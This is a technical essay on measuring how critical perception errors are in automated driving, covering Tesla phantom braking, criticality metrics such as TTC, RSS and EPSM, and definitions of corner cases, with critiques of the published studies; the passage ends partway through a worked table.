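Tesla owners have reported the kind of braking that a persistent or sudden phantom object can cause. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It had received 354 complaints in nine months about the cars braking at highway speed for no apparent reason, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022).

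In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA sought much the same quantities as Kaul and colleagues. For each of the 148 video clips that Tesla had identified as false-positive slowdowns, the agency asked for the peak and average deceleration, the duration, and the speed before and after. An engineer can use these figures to find both the hardest braking and the total speed lost. The figures describe cars that really braked, unlike the scores from nuScenes.

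NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency announced the decision on 2 July. NHTSA's closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists about 25,900 incidents from the agency's and Tesla's records and no crashes. Typically, a car slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road.

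A loss of 10 to 20 mph (4.5 to 8.9 m/s) would be critical or imminent on the FSR scale. But the regulator cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", mainly because the cars stayed in their lanes and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

FSR does not include the vehicle behind, so it could not have led to that conclusion. If a car loses 15 mph (6.7 m/s) and the driver behind slows down in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by about 10 m. A driver who started 60 m behind would not hit the car, but one who started 8 m behind would.

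The absence of crashes is reassuring, but it was partly because the driver behind usually left enough room and the Tesla driver usually intervened within seconds. A driverless vehicle would have nobody to press the accelerator. NHTSA also states that closing the inquiry is not a finding that no defect exists. Complaints had dropped by then, from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem.

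### Two cars that stopped on a freeway

Two fatal crashes have since renewed interest in the subject. On the evening of 6 October 2025, a truck hit a Tesla Model 3 standing in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida and killed its driver, as WKMG's *Deltona man killed when big rig strikes Tesla stopped on I-4* (2025) reported at the time. Shortly after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a pickup hit another Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and its driver also died.

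Neither crash attracted much attention until 2026, when the website Electrek matched them by time, place and model to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. Both reports list the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. Tesla redacted the description of each crash and the software version. The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether each car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

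Phantom braking could have stopped the cars, and Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* calls it an obvious candidate. The article also says the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system was holding the car. The Next Web suggests another possibility, since Full Self-Driving brings the car to a controlled stop if the driver keeps ignoring its warnings. In that case the car would have stopped because the driver didn't respond, and perception might have worked perfectly.

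The known details don't fit the usual complaints very well. Both cars stopped completely, at night, whereas the cars in those complaints slowed briefly without stopping, often in sunshine. They were also 2020 models, which the inquiry did not cover. None of this rules out a phantom, especially if the driver could not override the braking. The entry "Verified Engaged" doesn't settle the matter either, because Tesla must report any crash in which the system was active within 30 seconds of the impact, and the cars may have been standing there for longer than that.

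Whatever the cause, FSR would be a poor measure of the danger in these two cases. A car that brakes from 65 mph to a standstill loses 29 m/s. The braking demand then drops to zero, even though the car is standing in a lane where trucks are approaching at full speed.

Tesla's internal data could probably explain both stops. In a different case, an Australian court may soon give an outsider access to such data. That case is a class action on behalf of about 10,000 owners who allege phantom braking, among other things. According to Reuters' *Judge may order expert access to Tesla engineering systems* (2026), the owners' lawyers complained that the documents Tesla had handed over lacked crucial technical information. The judge suggested letting an independent expert examine the company's engineering systems, and the case returns to court on 12 November.

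## Testing metrics against objects labelled critical

Braking demand, TTC and a changed path can each rank a different missed object as the most critical. To find out which ranking is right, an engineer needs objects whose criticality is already known, and can then count how often each metric agrees. Researchers at the University of Tübingen have tried this twice, both times with DeepAccident, a collection of simulated traffic scenes, many of which end in a crash.

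### A test with only colliding cars

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) made the first attempt in *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*. They used 159 scenarios in which the ego vehicle and a second vehicle collide, and checked in which of the 4,995 frames each metric marked the second vehicle as critical. Few people would dispute that a car about to hit the ego vehicle is critical, so this is a sensible ground truth. But the test includes no uncritical objects, so it does not penalise false alarms, and a rule that marked every object as critical would get a perfect score.

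This also affects the group's two proposed improvements. The first combines metrics and marks an object as critical if any of them does. The second applies a metric in both directions. If a truck is approaching from behind, for example, the ego vehicle's own braking distance is irrelevant, but the ego vehicle is an obstacle ahead of the truck. Both ideas are reasonable, but they can only add marked objects, so neither could have lowered a score in this test. The reported improvement of up to 100% therefore doesn't show how many harmless objects the combinations would also mark.

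One of the tested metrics avoids a known weakness of TTC, which is infinite when two cars drive close together at the same speed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a set of rules for how an automated vehicle should behave, including the distances it should keep. Researchers who evaluate perception treat any object closer than its RSS distance as critical. For one car following another, the distance is

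d = max(0, v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂))

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b₁ or harder, while the front car brakes at b₂ at most. The formula subtracts the front car's shortest stopping distance from the longest distance the rear car might need to stop.

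If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b₁ = 4 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s², the distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m, so a car 2 m ahead is clearly critical. The assumed braking rates act much like a threshold, although Gamerdinger and colleagues count it as an advantage that RSS needs none. If the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², the distance drops to 13 m, and a car 25 m ahead is no longer critical.

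### 5.46 million labelled objects

In 2026 Gamerdinger and colleagues built a much larger dataset that includes uncritical objects. They used 480 DeepAccident scenarios, each seen from four vehicles, which gave them 161,744 frames and 5,461,327 objects with a label for criticality. They then calculated the precision and recall of each metric and combined the two in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

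F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. For example, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1, F1 is 0.18, while the arithmetic mean is 0.5.

Modified TTC takes acceleration into account. The criticality index function (CIF) divides the square of the ego vehicle's speed by TTC, so fast approaches count for more. Time-to-accident (TTA) measures the time from the start of an evasive action to the collision. SACRED is a set of safe distances for motorways, based on German traffic rules. The last two rows show models that the researchers trained on the labels. A random forest, for instance, classifies an object by combining the results of many decision trees.

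| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Modified TTC | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| CIF | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| TTA | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| SACRED | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| RSS | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

TTC and TTA have almost the same F1 score but make opposite errors. Almost every object that TTC marks is labelled critical, but TTC misses 92% of the critical objects. TTA finds nearly all of them because it marks nearly every object.

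TTA's precision and recall imply that at most 7.9% of the objects in the test were critical, because TTA cannot have marked more objects than there were. If the true share is close to that, marking every object would give an F1 of about 0.15, slightly better than TTA's, and picking objects at random would give about the same precision as TTA, SACRED and modified TTC.

TTA may have performed poorly because of its formula. The version printed in the 2025 comparison includes the ego vehicle's speed and a mean speed, but not distance. If the 2026 study used the same formula, cars 5 m and 80 m away would get the same value at the same speeds.

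RSS has the highest F1 of the established metrics, but it misses three quarters of the critical objects. F1 penalizes a missed critical object as much as a false alarm, so an engineer who considers a miss ten times worse would need a different score to rank the metrics.

### A pedestrian can turn around

For pedestrians alone, TTC's recall drops to 0.03. Suppose a woman is walking along the kerb at 1.4 m/s, parallel to the road and 2 m from the path of the approaching ego vehicle. If her velocity stays constant, they never meet and TTC is infinite. But if she turns towards the road, she reaches the vehicle's path in about 1.4 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 20 m at 50 km/h. A car driving parallel to the ego vehicle couldn't turn sideways so quickly, so assuming constant velocity is less risky for cars than for pedestrians.

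Gamerdinger and colleagues designed a metric for pedestrians and cyclists. They assume that a pedestrian can move at 2.8 m/s in nearly any direction, and check whether the area the pedestrian could reach overlaps with the area the car could reach. The metric always classifies pedestrians on the road ahead as critical if they are within twice the car's braking distance. For pedestrians, it has a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.45. The reported F1 is 0.57, compared with 0.39 for RSS, but the formula gives 0.61 for these values, so the researchers may have averaged the scores differently.

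Even the new metric misses more than half of the pedestrians labelled critical. Although RSS was not designed specifically for pedestrians, it does slightly better on them than on all objects together. The difference between cars and pedestrians therefore explains only part of the low scores, and the labels may explain more.

### Labels made from metrics

Because criticality has no standard definition, Gamerdinger and colleagues labelled objects in two ways. In the first, they assumed that established metrics are correct and labelled an object critical if it was closer than its RSS distance, its TTC was below 3 s, and its CIF exceeded 100.

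This is an odd basis for a test whose conclusion is that the same metrics are unsuitable. It also reverses the group's 2025 advice to mark an object as critical if any one metric does. A car driving 2 m ahead at the same speed has an infinite TTC, so the first method labels it uncritical, although a similar case in the 2025 comparison showed why TTC isn't enough on its own. The CIF condition is strict at low speed. If a car approaches a child at 5 m/s (18 km/h), CIF reaches 100 only when TTC has dropped to 0.25 s.

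Requiring three metrics to agree does not provide three independent checks, because CIF is calculated from TTC. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* found the same problem more widely. With its wide filter, every pair of established metrics it compared had a correlation stronger than 0.69.

The second method uses the ego vehicle's trajectory, which is known from the simulation, and estimates where each object could go. Cars and cyclists can steer only up to a maximum angle, so their area is a polygon. For pedestrians it is a circle with the radius

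r = time horizon × walking speed

An object is labelled critical if it could collide with the ego vehicle or at least cross its trajectory. Gamerdinger and colleagues prefer a cautious label, and the circle they use for pedestrians is cautious for someone who is already walking. But its radius depends on walking speed, so a child standing still at the kerb has a radius of zero and is labelled uncritical until they start walking. The pedestrian metric uses a speed of 2.8 m/s for everyone, so it could correctly mark the child as critical, and the test would count this as a false alarm.

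The time horizon matters too, because doubling it quadruples the area of the circle. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s has a circle with a radius of 2.8 m for a 2 s horizon and 5.6 m for a 4 s horizon. The paper describes the horizon only as "limited" and gives no value.

They also do not explain how they combined the two kinds of label for the test, but the results limit the possibilities. If every critical object had to meet the three conditions of the first method, TTC's recall would be 1, but it was 0.08, and CIF's was 0.06. So if the labelling and the test used the same thresholds, the first method accounts for at most 6% of the critical objects, and the reachable areas alone account for the rest. This could also explain TTC's precision of 0.99. An object that would hit the ego vehicle by going straight on can reach its path, so the second method would also label it critical.

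### What the random forest learned

The random forest's F1 of 0.94 shows that it can reproduce these labels, but not that the labels identify danger. Suppose one team labels every pedestrian within 5 m of the car's path as critical, another team uses 8 m, and each trains a model on its own labels. With enough examples, both models could reach an F1 close to 1, although they disagree about everyone between 5 and 8 m. F1 can't show which distance is better, because it compares each model only with its own team's labels.

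The random forest probably learned the labelling convention. It received each object's class, size, direction, relative position and relative velocity, which are most of the quantities needed to calculate the reachable areas. It also received the number of lidar points on the object and whether the camera could see it, although a child hidden behind a parked car is no less critical than a visible one. The established metrics were not trained on the labels, so the gap between 0.35 and 0.94 mostly reflects whether a method had been trained on the convention.

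The score of 0.94 may overstate even how well the forest learned the convention. Gamerdinger and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, and describe the split as "layered", which probably means that both parts had the same share of critical objects. They do not state whether they kept each scenario in one part. If they divided the objects at random, the same car could be in the training data in one frame and in the test data in the next, having moved only slightly. The training and test data could also include the same moment seen from different vehicles among the four. In either case, a model could do well partly by remembering the scene.

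They also chose each trained model's decision threshold, the score above which an object counts as critical, by trying values from 0.01 to 0.99 and keeping the one with the best F1 on the test set. This is a mistake in principle, because the test set should play no part in choosing the model, but it matters less than how they split the data. It probably raised the scores very little, since they fitted a single number to about a million objects.

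The abstract reports an F1 score of 0.96 and a 275% improvement over the best established metric. The best F1 score in the results table is 0.9359, 164% higher than the 0.3545 for RSS. The 275% figure appears to be a ratio reported as an increase, because 0.96 is about 2.7 times 0.35.

### Distance, path and time in one weight

Other researchers have built criticality into a perception score without first testing it against labels. In the Object Criticality Model, Ceccarelli and Montecchi give each object three values between 0 and 1. The first depends on the current distance d:

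κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d / D)²)

D is the distance at which the value reaches zero. The second value, κ_r, uses the same formula for how close the object would come if nobody changed velocity, with a limit R. The third, κ_t, uses it for the time until then, with a limit T. The total weight is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

*Object criticality for safer navigation* describes the total as a linear combination of the three values, but the formula multiplies their shortfalls (1 − κ) and subtracts the product from 1, so a single high value makes the total high. With D = 30 m, a car 5 m behind the ego vehicle and driving away has κ_d = 0.97, and its total is also 0.97 even though the other two values are zero. An object heading exactly for the ego vehicle's centre has κ_r = 1 and therefore the maximum total, whether it would arrive in 2 seconds or in 60.

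The weights replace the plain counts in recall and precision:

safety-weighted recall = Σ κ′ (found) / (Σ κ (found) + Σ κ (missed))

reliability-weighted precision = Σ κ (found) / (Σ κ′ (found) + Σ κ′ (phantom))

Here κ comes from the ground truth and κ′ from the detector's output, and both ratios have an upper limit of 1. Because weighted recall uses the detector's own estimate in the numerator, overestimating the danger of one object can compensate for missing another. If two cars each have a true weight of 0.5, and the detector misses one but reports the other as much closer than it is, with a weight of 1, weighted recall is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5), a perfect score. Weighted precision drops to 0.5, so an engineer checking both values would notice that something is wrong.

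Ceccarelli and Montecchi calculated average precision from these ratios for 1,500 combinations of D, R and T. When a detected box had to be within 0.5 m of the real car, their nine detectors ranked differently than under ordinary average precision in 567 combinations. With a limit of 4 m, the ranking differed in 1,425. Many of the detectors had nearly equal ordinary scores. In one example, the top detector led the runner-up by 0.874 to 0.872 on ordinary average precision, but the runner-up led by 0.891 to 0.884 on the weighted version. They recommend setting D, R and T according to the application, which is reasonable, but they offer no test for whether the settings are correct.

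Ceccarelli and Montecchi later tested whether the weights would help a planner, using PKL, which measures how much a planned path changes. On ten nuScenes recordings, discarding objects with a low weight reduced one detector's median PKL from 22.7 to 9.0. Keeping every object with a very high weight, even if the detector had little confidence in it, raised the median to 27.3 because this also kept many phantom objects. But in one scene, a similar rule kept a real bus that the detector would otherwise have dropped. The two researchers caution that PKL doesn't measure safety, and that studies of such scores rarely show that using the scores makes driving safer.

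### Putting a number on injury

The Object Criticality Model doesn't distinguish between a pedestrian and a truck. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier score from the Tübingen group that does include the harm a collision would do. It uses RSS to determine which missed objects count, then multiplies the frame's detection score by a factor based on the worst of these misses. The factor is 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. These values come largely from dividing the range from 0 to 1 into steps, so they don't reflect any measured ratio between a serious and a minor injury. In one scene, a detector found five of nine objects but missed a cyclist who was at risk of being killed, so its safety score was 0.

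Five years later, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, proposed a more detailed score that also covers lane detection. For vehicles, criticality depends partly on TTC:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 · (TTC − 2.5)))

EPSM's criticality, C, is 0.99 at a time to collision (TTC) of 1 s, 0.5 at 2.5 s and 0.01 at 4 s. EPSM also calculates how soon and how closely two vehicles would pass each other, and uses whichever value gives the highest criticality. As the formula is printed, a short time until passing is enough to make criticality high, whatever the distance. A car that will pass 20 m to the side in one second therefore has a criticality of 0.99, even if it is on the other side of a motorway barrier.

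Severity, I, is also a number from 0 to 1, and the weight of a missed object is W = C · I. For collisions between vehicles, a 75% probability of death gives I = 0.9, and a moderate injury that is certain to occur, such as a simple fracture, gives I = 0.2. The probable death at a TTC of 3 s and the fracture at a TTC of 2 s then have the same weight, 0.16. If the constant 3 in the exponent were 1, the death would weigh almost three times as much as the fracture. The constant determines both how smoothly criticality decreases with time and how much sooner an injury must occur to count as much as a death.

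For pedestrians, EPSM takes the probability of serious injury from a model that other researchers fitted to real accidents:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(2.9893 − 0.0013V² − 0.0286A))

V is the impact speed, evidently in km/h, and A is the pedestrian's age in years. At 50 km/h, P is 63% for a ten-year-old and 93% for an eighty-year-old. EPSM converts these to severities of 0.51 and 0.74, so missing the older person counts nearly one and a half times as much, because older people are more easily injured. Someone who counted the years of life at stake would probably weight the child more heavily, and accident data can't settle which approach is right. EPSM also treats a probability of serious injury below 50% as no predicted harm to the pedestrian, although it still gives such cases a severity of up to 0.4.

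To combine the objects in a scene, EPSM multiplies the worst weight by 16 and the second worst by 4:

S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

where w is the weight and c the criticality of each object. Correctly detected objects presumably add nothing to the numerator, since otherwise perfect detection could not score 1. Suppose ten objects all have a criticality of 1, and perception misses only one, with a severity of 0.9. S is then 1 − 14.4/28, or 0.49. On EPSM's scale for its final score, this means "bad, low probability of minor injuries", although the missed object represents a probable death. With thirty objects instead of ten, S rises to 0.70, which counts as good. The same fatal miss therefore has less effect on a busy street, whereas the 2020 score would be zero in both cases if the collision would probably kill someone.

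Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on the same 159 crash scenarios, using statistical models of a lidar and a lane detector instead of neural networks. The average F1 for objects was 0.97, while the average EPSM score was 0.55. EPSM is therefore stricter, but they did not check whether lower scores are associated with more frequent or more severe crashes.

### Crashes, experts and reruns

A better test would need a ground truth that doesn't come from another metric. Crashes provide only part of this, because an object that the car hit was certainly critical, but one it missed may have been critical too. If two children run into the road and the car hits one and misses the other by 0.3 seconds, labelling by outcome would class the second child as uncritical. Real accident records often lack the positions and speeds needed to calculate a metric. In DeepAccident, the colliding vehicles were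 chosen by design, so the number of crashes doesn't show how often they would happen.

Most recorded crashes involve human drivers. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2023) used a German accident database to look for circumstances that increase criticality. It distinguishes circumstances that are dangerous in human traffic from those that become relevant only when a vehicle relies on sensors, and a database of human crashes may contain few examples of the second kind. The method also needs a validated metric and a suitable threshold to decide whether a circumstance increases criticality, so the problem of validating metrics has to be solved first.

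Experts could judge objects directly, including those the car did not hit. *Object criticality for safer navigation* proposes asking experienced drivers and safety experts whether the resulting trajectories look safer. People can recognise a risk that no formula covers, such as a child chasing a ball. But they judge what looks dangerous to a human, as the online workers who rated PKL's animations did, and they may not know how a particular planner would react. Labelling 5.46 million objects at five seconds each would also take one person more than four working years, so experts could rate only a sample. They would sometimes disagree.

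Rerunning a scene in a closed-loop simulator, where the car acts and the traffic responds, comes closest to measuring criticality as defined. An engineer could remove a pedestrian from the object list for one second and repeat the scene 100 times with small variations. If the car hits her in 30 of those runs, but in only 1 of 100 runs when she stays on the list, then perceiving her during that second prevented about 29 collisions per 100 runs. The procedure would also identify uncritical objects, such as a parked car whose removal changes nothing.

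Those 29 collisions apply only to one planner and a gap of exactly one second, and they depend on how the simulated pedestrian reacts. Ceccarelli and Montecchi decided against using a simulator in their own study because simulators give biased estimates of real performance and few complete driving systems work in them. *How unsafe was the scenario?* (2025) takes a related approach without removing any objects. It has a reference vehicle follow the tested vehicle's trajectory and uses a set of alternative futures to measure how close the scenario came to a collision. The result depends on which futures the engineer includes.

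Schreier and colleagues used reruns to compare scores for whole detectors. Doing the same for individual objects would take far more simulation, but a sample of a few thousand might be enough to check whether objects with a low TTC, a short RSS distance or a high EPSM weight are the ones whose removal leads to crashes. A metric could fail this test, and so could a model trained on the 2026 labels.

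## Corner cases: when rarity matters and when it does not

Most of the metrics discussed so far, including time-to-collision and braking demand, measure danger. Researchers who study corner cases look for unusual situations instead, because neural networks learn from examples and may fail on anything the examples do not cover. If these gaps explained most perception failures, engineers could find critical scenarios by looking for rare ones.

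### From dead pixels to people behind trailers

Much of this research builds on a taxonomy from TU Braunschweig and Volkswagen. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, illustrate its five levels with scenes like these:

| Level | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Local outlier | A leaf on the windscreen, or dead pixels |
| Pixel | Global outlier | The setting sun overexposes the image |
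| Domain | Domain shift | Heavy snow, or traffic on the left after the Channel Tunnel |
| Object | Single-point anomaly | A bear in a residential street, or a person on crutches |
| Scene | Contextual anomaly | A fallen tree on the road |
| Scene | Collective anomaly | A demonstration, or a rush-hour traffic jam |
| Scenario | Risky (known, dangerous) | Overtaking a cyclist |
| Scenario | Novel (unknown, harmless) | Joining a motorway, if the training data never showed it |
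| Scenario | Anomalous (unknown, dangerous) | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

The taxonomy's levels rank corner cases from the easiest to the hardest to detect in theory. Software can detect overexposure from a single image, but it needs a sequence of images to detect that somebody has suddenly stepped into the road. The order has little to do with danger. Low sun is on the bottom level although it can hide a pedestrian, and joining a motorway is on the top level although the taxonomy classes it as harmless.

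Many of the examples are not rare either. Commuters meet traffic jams, cyclists and low sun every week.

### Rare, dangerous or badly handled

Researchers disagree about which properties a corner case must have. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) defines corner cases as data that "occur infrequently or represent a critical situation". This definition covers rare but harmless data as well as common but dangerous situations. Breitenstein and colleagues describe corner cases as unexpected and unknown, but this description excludes the risky scenarios in their own table.

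They also adopt an older definition by Bolte and colleagues, which requires "a non-predictable relevant object/class in a relevant location". Bolte's team had a network predict the next frame of a video and compared the prediction with the real frame. By that test, a sudden lane change could be a corner case even if drivers make them often.

*A Semi-Automated Corner Case Detection and Evaluation Pipeline* (Tülleners, Moers and colleagues, 2023) defines a perception corner case as a situation that may lead to erroneous detections and, as a result, to an unexpected situation during driving. Under this definition, a corner case does not have to be rare. The review *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes a distinction between edge cases, where a single parameter is at its limit, such as extremely heavy rain, and corner cases, where ordinary values combine in an unusual way,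 such as drizzle, dusk and a pedestrian in dark clothes.

Tülleners and colleagues identify corner cases for a specific detector, so another network would produce a different list of corner cases from the same recordings. They start with conditions that experts expect to be difficult, including oncoming headlights at night, people in wheelchairs, traffic cones and traffic jams. Software then searches nuScenes for matching scenes. It recognises a traffic jam, for example, by at least ten vehicles moving in the same direction as a slow ego vehicle. Finally, the detector processes these scenes, and only the objects it misses count as corner cases.

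The procedure is a useful check on expert opinion, but it covers only missed objects. If the headlights cause a false pedestrian detection, that error does not count as a corner case.

### Rare on the road, in the data or inside the network

"Rare" can mean that a scene is uncommon on the road, uncommon in the training data, or unlike anything in the network's internal representation of that data.

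Rain is common on European roads, but Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images, contains no bad weather, so a network trained only on Cityscapes has had no training on rain. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) criticises the older taxonomy for ignoring such gaps. It also points out that the taxonomy treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sell systems that automate driving only in traffic jams.

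An event that is rare on the road can also be common in a dataset, because developers can collect or simulate as many examples of it as they like. *TaCarla* (2026), a dataset from the CARLA simulator, contains 353 scenarios of one accident type and 43 of blocked intersections. Bench2Drive, another dataset from the same simulator, has 28 and 582. The accident is therefore more common than the blocked intersection in TaCarla but rarer in Bench2Drive, and the counts don't measure how often drivers meet either event.

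Rarity also changes over time. When e-scooters first appeared in cities, existing datasets did not contain them, but within months a car might have passed dozens a day.

Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case by the training data alone. A new image x with the correct label y is a corner case if

P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the training data. They distinguish semantic corner cases, such as an unknown animal in an otherwise normal street, from covariate ones, such as fog, which change the whole image but not the kinds of object in it. By this definition, a child running out from behind a parked car is not a perception corner case if the data cover children and parked cars. Schmidt and colleagues treat the hidden child as a reason to drive slowly, not as a gap in the data.

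Taken literally, however, the definition makes every new photograph a corner case, since no two are identical. Engineers therefore need a measure of similarity. Schmidt and colleagues pass every training image through the part of the network that extracts features, average each feature over the image and store the resulting list of numbers. A new image is unusual if its list is far from its 50th-nearest neighbour among the stored ones. In a second version, they fit a smooth probability distribution to the stored lists.

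### What a network finds unfamiliar

They tested the second version on a network trained on Cityscapes and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image gets a more unusual value than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. On a dataset of real fog, rain, snow and night scenes, AUROC was 99.9%.

The score was just as high for A2D2, a dataset recorded in Germany, as most of Cityscapes was. It was lower (99.1%) for Cityscapes images with artificial rain added. German streets are unlikely to be more unusual for the network than rain, so the method may partly be detecting a different camera. Schmidt and colleagues also suggest this as the reason for the lower score in rain. An image can therefore be rare in the network's representation for reasons unrelated to danger.

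The results for artificial fog are more encouraging. Visibility in the table is derived from the fog density. The last two columns show how well two networks, P2F and U3HS, labelled the pixels of the image.

| Visibility | AUROC for detecting the fog | P2F: pixel score | U3HS: pixel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 67.8% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| 300 m | 87.2% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| 150 m | 98.5% | 68.5% | 51.9% |

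Fog that harms the networks more is also easier to detect, so Schmidt and colleagues suggest that light fog is a less critical corner case. Their own experiment with lost cargo on the road casts doubt on this. The lightest fog was hardly detectable in these images, with an AUROC of 60.5%, but it made obstacles much harder to find for one of the two networks. To find 95% of the obstacle pixels, U3HS had to wrongly flag 26% of the normal pixels in clear air and 45% in the lightest fog. For P2F, the false alarms stayed at about 16%.

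Average uncertainty was a poor substitute for this measure of familiarity. For images from India, the internal features of U3HS gave an AUROC of 99.8%, but its average uncertainty gave only 9.5%. A value this far below 50% means the network's average uncertainty was usually lower for Indian streets than for the German ones it had trained on.

### A definition based on expected loss

Heidecker and colleagues (2024) define corner cases by how much error to expect and how much the error matters. An input x is a corner case if

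min over ŷ of ∫ w(x, y, c) · l(y, ŷ) · p(y | x) dy > τ

Here y is the true answer and ŷ the prediction. The loss l measures how wrong the prediction is, p(y | x) is the probability of each possible answer given the input, and w is a weight for relevance, which can depend on the context c, such as the distance to the object. The threshold τ is for the engineer to choose. (The published formula has "arg min", which would return a prediction, but the text describes the loss itself.)

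Suppose the camera shows an upright shape beside the road that has a 30% probability of being a pedestrian and a 70% probability of being a post. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1, weighted by 10 if the shape is a pedestrian and by 1 if it is a post. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 for predicting "post" and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for predicting "pedestrian". The lower expected loss is above a threshold of 0.5, so the shape is a corner case. If the same shape is far away and both weights are a tenth as large, the lower expected loss is 0.07, and the shape is not a corner case.

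The calculation does not include how often the car meets such shapes, so a corner case can be common. It can also be temporary. Heidecker and colleagues write that a sample stops being a corner case once further examples like it would no longer improve the network.

The formula fits this description only partly. If p(y | x) is the true probability, the expected loss depends on how ambiguous the image is, not on the network. A pedestrian any person would recognise has an expected loss of zero, even if the network misses her every time. If p(y | x) is the network's own estimate, the result depends on whether that estimate is reliable. If the network gives the pedestrian a probability of 0.1%, the expected loss for "post" would be 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, so the network's worst mistake would not count as a corner case.

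Heidecker and colleagues recognise that the estimates must be well calibrated, and warn that calibration is useless once the data change. Engineers with labelled test data can avoid this problem by calculating the network's actual loss. They still have to choose the weights, which in effect means deciding how critical each object is. The paper demonstrates the definition only on an artificial two-class problem.

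### Giving some wrong pixels more weight

Some of the same researchers had already tried out a set of weights. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, apply them to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score for one class is intersection over union:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the correct pixels, FP the pixels wrongly assigned to the class and FN the pixels of the class that the network missed. The weighted version is

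IoU_w = TP / (TP + Σ w(i))

where the sum runs over the wrong pixels i. If 80 pixels are correct and 20 are wrong, IoU is 0.8. If each wrong pixel has a weight of 3, IoU_w drops to 80 / 140, or 0.57. With a weight of 0.5 it rises to 0.89.

Five criteria determine the weight. A wrong pixel counts for more if many pedestrians or riders are around it, if the network's confidence is low, if the predicted class is unusual in that part of the image, if the pixel shows something close by, or if the mistake could be costly, such as labelling a person as road. For the last criterion, the researchers based the weights on the costs of accidents with injuries of varying severity.

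Two of the criteria are questionable as measures of danger. The confidence criterion gives a low-confidence mistake more weight than a high-confidence one, although a planner is more likely to act on the latter. The closeness criterion is called time-to-collision, but it assumes a speed of 50 km/h everywhere, so it actually measures distance. It gives a car driving away the same weight as an oncoming car at the same distance.

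The researchers trained a network on Cityscapes and picked three images for each type of corner case. They simulated hardware corner cases with motion blur because the dataset contains no hardware faults. The scores are averages over all classes.

| Type of corner case | IoU | Weighted IoU | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 54.1% | 49.0% | −5.1 |
| Scene, collective | 78.0% | 75.7% | −2.3 |
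| Scene, contextual | 76.2% | 74.9% | −1.3 |
| Hardware | 79.5% | 79.0% | −0.5 |
| Object | 80.1% | 80.5% | +0.3 |
| Physical, such as overexposure | 78.3% | 79.1% | +0.8 |

They conclude that domain shifts and unusual quantities of known objects are the most relevant types for this network. That ranking does not follow rarity, since crowded streets are more common than unknown objects. But three images per type are too few to support a firm conclusion. For unknown objects, the weighted score was slightly higher than the ordinary one overall but 3.6 points lower in one of the three images. Cityscapes also puts animals and pushchairs in a catch-all class that the usual scoring ignores, which may make unknown objects appear less harmful than they are.

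The result for overexposure needs the same caution, given the crashes in sun glare under Tesla's driver assistance.

In another test, the researchers relabelled part of a pedestrian as road. The altered image had an ordinary score of 60.7%, close to the average for a single image, and a weighted score of 56.0%. They do not report the weighted score before the change, so part of the difference between the two scores may come from the scene itself.

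### Three scenes in three different orders

The simple product of exposure, perception failure, collision and severity can show when rarity matters. In the following example, all numbers are invented and collision severity is the same in every scene.

| Scene | Encounters per million km | Missed by perception | Misses that end in a collision | Expected collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
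| Pedestrian in a costume | 0.01 | 5% | 50% | 0.00025 |
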